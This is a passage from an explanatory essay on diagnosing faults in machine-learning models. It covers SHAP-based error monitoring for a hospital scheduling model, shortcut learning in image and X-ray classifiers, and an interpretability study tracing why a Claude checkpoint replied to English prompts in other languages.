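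The asthma case therefore falls short of a confirmed diagnosis of the model's error. It is easier to establish that the design assumption was wrong, because the records include no patients treated at home and so cannot be used to estimate anyone's risk there. How wrong the model was about asthma patients in particular remains unknown.

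## Swapped room codes in a hospital scheduling model

The pneumonia model's fault came from its training data, but other faults begin after deployment, when the data fed to a model change. Engineers usually watch for these faults by tracking the model's overall error, but a fault that affects few cases barely changes it. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, planted such a fault in a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The fault became visible when they calculated how much each input added to the error.

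### Rooms 6 and 13

The preprint *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes data on 147,000 procedures between June 2012 and May 2016, with 2,185 inputs for each. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees on the first year of data and treated the next three years as deployment. They swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the deployment, or about June 2015. The same error could occur in a real system if someone renumbered the rooms in one database but not another.

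The swap was visible in the graph for the room 6 input but not in the graph of overall error. This input had reduced the model's error on average before the swap but increased it afterwards, and the change was abrupt enough to show when the problem began.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

The method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the prediction. Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when it knows only the inputs in the set $S$. The Shapley value of input $j$ is

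$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is the difference that input $j$ makes when the model already knows $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. So $\phi_j$ is the average difference that the input makes, over every order in which the model could learn the inputs. The values always add up to the prediction $f(x)$:

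$$v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j = f(x)$$

SHAP is a family of methods that apply this rule to machine-learning models. As an illustration, take a model with two inputs and a procedure that turns out to last 120 minutes:

| What the model knows | Predicted minutes | Squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 90 | 900 |
| Room | 100 | 400 |
| Type of procedure | 130 | 100 |
| Both | 150 | 900 |

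The room adds 10 minutes to the prediction if it is included first and 20 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is 15. The type of procedure adds 40 if included first and 50 if included second, so its value is 45. Together they account for the 60 minutes between the average of 90 and the prediction of 150.

There are $2^{2185}$ possible sets of the 2,185 inputs, too many to list. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm avoids listing them by using the structure of the decision trees.

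### From the prediction to its error

To divide the error instead, we define $v(S)$ as the model's average loss when it is given only the inputs in $S$. In the table, adding the room first lowers the squared error by 500 and adding it second raises it by 800, so the room contributes an average of +150. The type of procedure contributes −150. Both inputs raised the prediction, so SHAP values for the prediction alone could not have shown that the room increased the error and the type of procedure reduced it.

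For squared error, the two kinds of attribution are closely related. If $m$ is the prediction and $y$ the true duration, then $(y - m)^2 = y^2 - 2ym + m^2$, and the $y^2$ part is the same whatever the model knows. Therefore

$$\phi_j(\text{error}) = \phi_j(m^2) - 2y\,\phi_j(m)$$

For the room, this gives 3,750 − 2 × 120 × 15 = 150, as before. In *qshap*, Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use this identity to compute exact contributions for boosted trees, which are trained one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones. Their software can therefore process one tree at a time instead of every pair of trees. They designed it to divide up $R^2$, the share of variation that a model explains, but it also produces a figure for each input in each case, which is what monitoring requires. Lundberg and colleagues had used 200 background samples in place of the inputs withheld from the model,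 and assumed that the inputs were independent.

### How a small fault disappears in an average

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the overall error may not reveal a swap. Suppose procedures average 90 minutes, except in two equally busy rooms where they average 60 and 120 minutes. Together, these two rooms handle 2% of all cases. The model predicts each room's average, or 90 minutes if the room is unknown.

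Before the swap, the room code changes the prediction for a 60-minute case in the faster room from 90 to 60 minutes. This lowers the squared error from 900 to 0, a contribution of −900. After the swap, the code changes the prediction from 90 to 120 minutes, which raises the squared error from 900 to 3,600, a contribution of +2,700. The squared error in these two rooms has risen by 3,600 per case, but the average over all cases has risen by only 0.02 × 3,600 = 72.

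Durations also vary within each room. If their standard deviation is 40 minutes, the overall squared error was already 1,600, and the swap raises it to 1,672. The hospital in the experiment carried out about 700 procedures a week. With that many cases and normally distributed durations, the weekly average of the squared error has a standard deviation of about

$$1600\sqrt{2/700} \approx 86$$

so a rise of 72 would not stand out. The two rooms have about 14 of those cases. The average contribution of their room codes has a standard deviation of about 640, but the swap moves it by 3,600, more than five times as much. One week is enough to notice this, whereas the overall error would need most of a year to show the swap as clearly.

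### Faults that nobody had planted

Lundberg and colleagues also found two problems that they had not introduced. Shortly after the deployment period began, the error attributed to the general anaesthesia input rose sharply. They traced the increase to a group of procedures for which this field was blank because a link between the hospital's electronic records had temporarily broken.

The other problem developed gradually. An input recording atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat, reduced the model's error during training and early deployment, then became less useful and finally increased the error. New technology and staffing changes had altered how long it took to treat the condition by ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue, but the model still relied on durations from its training year. The mistake was the design assumption that these durations would stay the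 same, rather than a coding error.

These two discoveries are better evidence for the method than the room swap, because the investigators knew which of the 2,185 graphs to look at for the swap. But the investigators do not seem to have filled in the missing anaesthesia field and rerun the model, so that diagnosis stops at the second of the four steps. One planted swap also does not show how often the method would find such faults.

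### When the true outcome comes late

A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but it has to wait much longer to check a model's prediction of whether a patient will need hospital care in the next year. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the true outcomes may not be readily available. Without them, nobody can calculate the model's error or how much each input contributed to it.

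One alternative is to watch for changes in the SHAP values of the predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, reports that such changes can be more informative than changes in the inputs or predictions, but that they cannot reveal a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The swap in the simplified example is a change of that kind. Both codes are as common as before, and the model still predicts 60 minutes for one and 120 for the other, so the SHAP values of its predictions stay the same.

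*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a model's performance has changed and divides that estimate among the inputs. This addresses error more directly, but the method starts from a shift in the inputs, and swapping the codes of two equally busy rooms may not produce one. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, compares average SHAP values before and during a period of change and treats large increases as causes of greater error. However, its formula divides up the forecast rather than its error, and an input can raise a forecast while making it more accurate, as the type of procedure did in the earlier table.

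Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested how well SHAP values for predictions reveal changes in the data. They trained tree models on several datasets, altered the test data (mostly by adding noise), and compared the rankings of the most important inputs. On one synthetic dataset, a model's AUC fell from 94.71% to 84.55%, while the top five inputs stayed in the same order.

In the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, the changes included noise in age and race. The false positive rate (the share of people flagged among those who should not have been) rose from 37.84% to 70.39% in the group that Zafar and colleagues call protected, and from 10.17% to 36.17% in the other group. Age was never among the top five inputs, so a list of those inputs contained no sign that it had changed.

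Some of the stable rankings were not failures, because there was no loss of performance for SHAP to reveal. For example, when Zafar and colleagues added noise to data from a survey of consumer spending, one model's AUC went from 87.00% to 86.99%. A ranking also discards information, because an input's SHAP values can change a great deal without changing its rank. They propose combining several signals and raising an alarm if any of them changes. This raised an alarm in all 22 comparisons they list, but the data had changed in every one, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. Zafar and colleagues did not test attribution of the error.

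### Correlated inputs

Attributing the error also has a weakness when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose one surgeon performs every procedure in the 60-minute room, and the model subtracts 15 minutes for the room and 15 for the surgeon. Each input then contributes −450 to the squared error of a 60-minute case. After a swap, the room code adds 15 minutes instead, and the prediction becomes 90 minutes. The room then contributes +900 and the surgeon −900.

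The room's contribution still changes sign, but it moves by 1,350 instead of 3,600, so the swap is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. The surgeon's contribution doubles even though that input hasn't changed. Someone looking only at the surgeon's graph might investigate the wrong data.

Assuming that inputs are independent can cause further problems, because the model is then evaluated on combinations that never occur, such as a surgeon in a room where they never work. More generally, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models for which SHAP gives weight to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones.

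### False alarms from thousands of graphs

Testing each of 2,185 inputs for a change at the usual 5% significance level will produce about 109 false alarms each time. A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.00002 for each input. Lundberg and colleagues report a P-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the change in atrial fibrillation, which is far below this threshold. The corrected test would also easily detect the swap in the simplified example after a week, but it would take much longer to detect a fault in a room with only a few cases a month.

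Simpler monitors of the inputs have the same problem. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with 14 inputs and no real change, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, which compares histograms of old and new data, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. At the usual settings, a hospital with 100 procedures a day would need to pool several days of data for the index to be useful.

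Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms from other detectors, but the paper's tables show the same counts with and without it. One of these detectors, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raised fewer than one false alarm in 30 days. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise at least one on about half the days, so the supposedly uncorrected version probably already included a correction.

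Monitoring the inputs can also both raise false alarms and miss faults. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between one input and the outcome without changing how often any input value occurred. Monitors on 22 inputs raised occasional alarms even before the change began, and the alarms were unrelated to the size of the change.

### Checking the codes directly

A hospital could detect a room swap without SHAP, and perhaps sooner. If the error was in the table of room codes, comparing today's table with yesterday's would reveal it before the first affected procedure. Counting how often each code occurs would also work if one room was much busier than the other. Lundberg and colleagues point out that this check would miss a swap between equally used rooms. Counting the types of procedure in each room might still reveal it, for instance if heart operations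 suddenly appeared to move from one room to the other.

Counting blanks by week would probably have exposed the anaesthesia problem too. The atrial fibrillation problem is different, because the procedure's duration can change while the diagnosis remains just as common and just as correctly recorded. Finding this requires comparing predictions with true durations, though plotting the error separately for each diagnosis might have been enough.

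Checks on inputs can also find faults that would be missed by attributing the model's error to its inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that prioritises chronic patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, input monitoring detected a shift in the recorded results of the lactate dehydrogenase blood test. The shift apparently had little effect on the predicted risks, because the model gave that input little weight. Attributing the error would therefore have revealed little, although the data were wrong and a later model might have relied on them more heavily.

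Direct checks are hard to choose in advance. Looking for blanks in 2,185 columns is easy, but a check on rooms and procedure types involves a pair of inputs, and there are about 2.4 million possible pairs. Attributing the model's error to its inputs takes only one graph per input and doesn't require guessing which pair has gone wrong, provided the fault makes the predictions worse and the true outcomes arrive in time.

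## Image classifiers that recognised where a picture came from

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and expression. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

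In machine learning, a "Clever Hans" model gets its answers from a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates this with relying on a shortcut. A shortcut is harder to detect than the swapped room codes because it improves the model's predictions on ordinary test data. If engineers divided the model's error among its inputs, the cue would appear to reduce it.

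### A source tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 categories of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local patterns in eight overlapping regions of the picture and computes a weighted sum. The other was a deep network that had first learned to classify ImageNet pictures. Their average precision for horses was almost the same, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

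The deep network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's heat map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are much better evidence than the heat map alone because they change only the tag.

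The tag can't explain most of the classifier's score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of those pictures came from riding competitions, and the classifier relied partly on the hurdles. It recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for each region of the picture, which makes it easy to learn a rule about the bottom of the frame. The deep network had already learned about zebras and reddish-brown horses from ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied, so it needed the tag less.

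### Layer-wise relevance propagation

They made the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output score among the pixels by working backwards one layer at a time. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to it (usually its activation times a weight), the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

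Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons below in proportion to their contributions to its input. Suppose the score for "horse" is 4, with 3 coming from neuron A and 1 from neuron B. A receives 4 from the tag and 2 from the horse's body, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 for the tag and 1 for the body. B receives 1 from each, so its relevance of 1 splits equally. The tag ends up with 2.5 and the body with 1.5, which add up to the original score of 4.

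For a score of $wx$, the gradient saliency is $|w|$, but the relevance is $wx$. A black pixel with a value of zero therefore gets no relevance under the basic rule, however large its weight.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, the rule assigns 50 to one input and −49 to the other. A common remedy is to add a small number to the size of the denominator, which is 0.1 here. Adding 0.4 gives 10 and −9.8, which are less extreme but no longer add up to 1. Other versions ignore negative contributions or divide the relevance equally.

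Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of the method for different layers and models. For the last step of the Fisher vector classifier, they gave every pixel under a local pattern an equal share, so its heat maps look blurry. Because the map depends partly on such choices, a bright corner alone is only a reason to run a test, such as removing the tag.

The researchers also used LRP to measure how much a model relies on the background. They divided the average relevance of pixels outside the labelled object's bounding box by the average inside it, counting only pixels with positive relevance. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the deep network. The deep network's ratio was high for chairs, sofas and dining tables, probably because these often appear together and each helps to predict the others.

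### Grouping thousands of heat maps

Looking through heat maps one by one takes a long time, and a viewer can easily miss a pattern that occurs in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps for a category into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heat map for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
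3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering. This method links each map to others like it and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, called an eigengap, and show a person the groups it indicates.

If the maps formed four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. With four nearly separate groups, the smallest eigenvalues might be 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, and the jump after the fourth would indicate four groups.

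SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise horses. One group of maps highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because step 2 squeezes upright and wide pictures into the same shape, which changes the tag's position and proportions.

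Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so finding it again only showed that the method could work. The deep network was a better test, because they had inspected its heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing a problem. SpRAy found unusually distinct groups among the maps for aeroplanes, and in one group the relevance lay along the picture's borders.

The network needed square inputs, so the preprocessing padded each picture by repeating its outermost pixels. (This border is part of the picture the network receives, unlike the zeros that caused the traffic-light detector's blind spots.) Aeroplane pictures usually have plain blue sky at the edges, so padding them produces a smooth blue border, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected its output. The builders had wrongly assumed that the padding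 would carry no information about the category.

A person using SpRAy still has to recognise that a group of maps is suspicious. SpRAy also compares maps by position, so it would probably have more trouble with a tag that appeared in a different place in each picture. Its success with aeroplanes does not show how often it finds shortcuts that nobody suspects. Other researchers have tested this by planting shortcuts.

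Neither diagnosis is confirmed. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the cues and showed that they affected the output, but in their main text they do not report retraining a model without the tags or with a different border. As with the asthma model, the usual test could not confirm such a repair, because the test pictures contain the same tags.

### COVID-19 detectors and the origin of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported classifiers that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so the teams took positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. They designed the classifiers on the assumption that a model trained on the combined set would learn the signs of the disease rather than the differences between the sources.

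DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this assumption in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, other teams had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so DeGrave and colleagues built their own versions. Their results therefore apply directly to models built in the same way, and only indirectly to the other teams' models.

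They put together two datasets from public collections. The table gives each collection's size before they removed unsuitable pictures, such as side views.

| Dataset | Negative X-rays | Positive X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| I | 112,120 from one American hospital | 408 from scientific papers and websites |
| II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

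Dataset I was built using the approach of the published models. The source of each image determines its label exactly, so a model could get a perfect score by recognising the source, without learning anything about the disease. This also rules out a popular remedy, training a network to ignore any difference between sources, because the network would have to ignore the difference between sick and healthy patients too.

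The models did well on new pictures from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance as AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5, so "half" presumably means half of the margin over guessing, such as a fall from 1.0 to 0.75. (A 2021 news article from the university's Allen School (2021) says that accuracy fell by half, which would leave a nearly perfect model no better than guessing.)

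They had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, because both of its collections came from one region and the same research team had published them. But models trained on Dataset II also did well on test pictures from that dataset and badly on those from Dataset I. Dataset II's two Spanish collections came from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues tested several other possible causes of the drop in performance at new hospitals. Two simpler models showed the same drop, which suggests that the network's size was not the cause. The positive X-rays in Dataset I came largely from scientific papers, which tend to show obvious disease, whereas those in Dataset II were labelled using laboratory tests and included patients whose X-rays might look normal. When the researchers counted as positive only the X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs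 of COVID-19, the drop remained.

### What the maps and the altered X-rays showed

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines instead of using one. Their baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data, so each map shows why an X-ray's score differs from that of a typical negative X-ray.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease appears. They also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. Each source used a different style of marker. Other maps highlighted arrows, the corners of the picture or the diaphragm.

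DeGrave and colleagues also trained a CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert pictures from one set into pictures that resemble another. One network, $G$, turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another, $F$, does the reverse. Two further networks try to tell the converted pictures from real ones, which pushes $G$ and $F$ to copy whatever distinguishes the two sets. An additional penalty keeps each converted picture close to the original:

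$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(X)) - X\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(Y)) - Y\rVert_1$$

Here $X$ is a negative X-ray and $Y$ is a positive one. The penalty is zero if converting a picture and then converting it back reproduces the original exactly.

The converted X-rays had lighter or darker lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they often had different markers and borders too. These changes show how the collections differ, but they don't show which differences a classifier uses. So DeGrave and colleagues gave the converted pictures to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. They concluded that the CycleGAN had altered most of the features the classifiers relied on. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the changes together were enough to switch the classification.

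Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers lowered the classifier's log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative X-ray's odds by about a million. Their P-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive X-ray's score as much, and that only four raised the negative X-ray's score more.

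They also tested the position of the shoulders, which reached the top edge of the picture more often in COVID-positive X-rays. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

### Checks that did not need explanations

Testing the model on X-rays from other hospitals revealed a problem without any explanation method. A table of labels by source would have shown, even before training, that every positive picture in Dataset I came from one place and every negative picture from another. DeGrave and colleagues also averaged all the pictures in each collection, and the averages showed the differences in markers and borders.

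Another check is to train a separate model to detect a particular shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for properties such as sharpness and contrast. If a detector can separate positive from negative X-rays using one of these properties, a diagnostic model could too. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. But someone has to think of a shortcut before building a detector for it, and few people would have thought of the position of the shoulders.

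Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut if it works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the chest, in pictures from unfamiliar hospitals. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets. Shortcuts may therefore explain some of the performance that remained at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of disease, which is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure the share directly.

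They did not repair the fault. Dataset II was in effect an attempt to get better data, and it failed. They recommended collecting X-rays in the setting where doctors will use the model and predicting the severity of visible disease instead of a laboratory test result. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital should supply both positive and negative cases. The shortcuts probably did little direct harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, for purposes that remained unclear.

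### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now build classifiers on a general-purpose model that someone else trained without task labels, and a shortcut in that model can affect all of them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found such shortcuts and attributed them more to the design of the models than to the data.

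Kauffmann and colleagues began with COVID-19 again, using PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical pictures with their captions. A classifier built on its features had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on test pictures from the American hospital, but it gave false alarms for 40% of the patients without COVID-19 whose pictures came from papers and websites. Breaking the results down by source was enough to reveal this, but they could do so only because they knew where each picture came from.

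To find the cause without that information, they asked why PubMedCLIP treated two X-rays as similar. The model turns each picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, and the similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of matching entries. Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to each entry $\Phi_k$ for both pictures and multiplies the results:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

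The symbol $\otimes$ means that every part of one picture is paired with every part of the other. Suppose an entry is 4 for one X-ray (3 from printed text and 1 from the lungs) and 5 for another (4 from text and 1 from the lungs). The entry adds 4 × 5 = 20 to the similarity. Of this, 3 × 4 = 12 comes from text in both pictures and only 1 × 1 = 1 from the lungs in both.

In the pairs of COVID-positive X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues show, most of the similarity came from printed annotations. They also found that CLIP, the general model behind PubMedCLIP, matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. This fits the earlier finding that writing on an object can mislead CLIP. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself. But with pictures of people holding fish, all three models relied on the people.

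Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model learns. CLIP learns to match pictures with text from the internet, and any writing in the picture helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise two crops of the same picture as a pair. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops, so features of the person are enough to pair them.

The explanation is plausible, but comparing CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins doesn't show whether design or data caused the difference, because CLIP also learned from different pictures. A network trained on labels gives a somewhat better comparison for the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only pictures with people in them and balanced the classes, that network's accuracy fell by 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for SimCLR and 7.5 for Barlow Twins.

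### Noise in a detector of factory defects

The evidence that the design is at fault is strongest for D2Neighbors, which detects manufacturing defects. It compares a new picture with pictures of defect-free products by adding up the squared differences between their pixels, and reports a defect if even the closest matches differ greatly. LRP showed that much of the score came from the defects, but some came from the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then divided the relevance by frequency as well as by pixel, and found that the background's share came mostly from very fine detail.

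The formula itself causes this. Suppose a defect changes 10 pixels by 1 each, while noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1 each. The defect adds 10 to the score whichever power the formula uses, but the noise adds 100 with plain differences, 10 with squared differences and 0.1 with fourth powers. More training pictures would not change this weighting.

Kauffmann and colleagues predicted that the detector would be sensitive to changes in fine detail. To test this, they replaced a crude method of shrinking the pictures with one that avoids aliasing by smoothing them first. The pictures improved, but the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing had removed noise that previously raised every score, so many defective products now fell below the alarm threshold.

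They repaired the defect detectors by blurring every picture before it entered the model, and repaired CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. The table shows the results before and after each repair. PatchCore is a more sophisticated defect detector. F1 is a score that falls when a detector misses defects or raises false alarms.

| Model | Changed condition | Without repair: original → changed | With repair: original → changed |
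|---|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP, types of truck | Logo on every picture | 85.0% → 80.5% | 85.2% → 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, F1 | Smoother resizing | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| PatchCore, F1 | Smoother resizing | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.96 |

These three diagnoses pass all four steps, although the tests are narrow. Blurring removes the same fine detail as the smoother resizing, so it should work well against that change. A user who wants CLIP to read signs might not want its text features removed. In the main text, Kauffmann and colleagues also report no control in which they removed other feature maps at random.

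An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), reports that every detector it examined sometimes relied on the wrong features, each in its own way. It tried a different remedy, combining the detectors, and reports that this reduced the problem. Its findings weaken the claim by Kauffmann and colleagues to be the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning.

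They don't report a fix for PubMedCLIP or for the shortcuts that SimCLR and Barlow Twins used with fish. Removing text features from PubMedCLIP would be an obvious experiment, but their test set is too small to measure a modest improvement. It contains only 25 negative X-rays from papers and websites, so the 40% false alarm rate comes from ten pictures, and each picture changes the rate by four percentage points.

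## Faulty training data behind a language model that answered in Russian

The COVID-19 classifiers had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from, and a language model seems to have learned something similar about text. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, some early checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages. Researchers there examined the model's activations to find out why, and later found training data that would explain it.

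### Signs of Russian before the word "vodka"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes one of the prompts. In it, the writer is awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room, and feels like dying. The prompt is entirely in English, but the checkpoint replied in Russian. The most obvious possible cause is the thirteenth word, "vodka".

The investigators used an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe their content. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) answer a researcher's questions, but Anthropic's version wrote 256 tokens of free text about each activation. For the activation at "next", the sixth word of the prompt, its description included "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", the tenth word, it described a message in broken English, "likely translated from Russian". The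 model had not yet reached "vodka" at either point.

A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation $h$ from a few of its many components, gave the same picture. In symbols:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ and the $d_i$ are fixed lists of numbers, and $f_i$ is the strength of component $i$, which researchers call a feature. To work out what a feature represents, they look at the texts in which it is strongest and the next words it makes more likely. One feature made "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely, and it became active at "next" too. This agreement is useful because a sparse autoencoder only does simple arithmetic on the activation, so it is less able to introduce false information than a language model is.

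### From the descriptions to the training data

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the message, and the model still answered in Russian. The reply therefore did not depend on the word "vodka", but the swap doesn't show which words it did depend on. Rewriting the whole message in more idiomatic English would test whether the phrasing was the cue.

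They also looked at five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote anything in it, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the describer was not naming foreign languages at random. However, the test included no ordinary English conversations for comparison, so it doesn't show how often the descriptions name a foreign language when the model doesn't switch.

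Because the model seemed focused on the writer's "real" language, the team suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts into English but mistakenly left the replies in the original language in the examples the model learned to imitate. Translated text often keeps traces of the original language, and a model trained on such pairs could use those traces to predict the language of the reply. The team later found training data like this. If this explanation is right, the cause was a coding error in the broad sense that the data were not what their makers intended.

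The diagnosis stops at the second of the four steps. Neither account of the case reports that anyone corrected the data, retrained the model and found that the switching stopped. The system card attributes the behaviour to "earlier versions", which suggests it later became rare or disappeared, but many other changes during training could have caused that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also don't say how many mismatched examples there were or whether they covered all five languages. One way to test the diagnosis would be to continue training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the mismatched pairs and one with corrected pairs.

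The claims became stronger between February and May 2026. The February system card includes the descriptions, the Russia feature and the five transcripts, but not the champagne test or a cause in the data. The May paper adds both and says the data corroborated the team's hypothesis. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the paper, goes further and says the method helped researchers discover the training data "that caused this".

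The two accounts probably describe the same analysis, with the tool renamed in the paper, so they are not independent evidence. The system card calls the tool an activation oracle and leaves the details to later work, while the paper calls it a natural language autoencoder. However, their graphs of the five transcripts have almost identical captions.

The team might also have found the faulty data without an explanation method. A program that identifies the language of every prompt and reply would list all the mismatched pairs. Some would be legitimate, such as requests for a translation, but the team could have looked for English prompts with Russian replies, since that was how the model had failed. The descriptions added the idea that the prompts were translations.

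### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error of the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

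$AV(h)$ stands for the descriptions that the verbaliser might write for $h$, and $AR(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from $z$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

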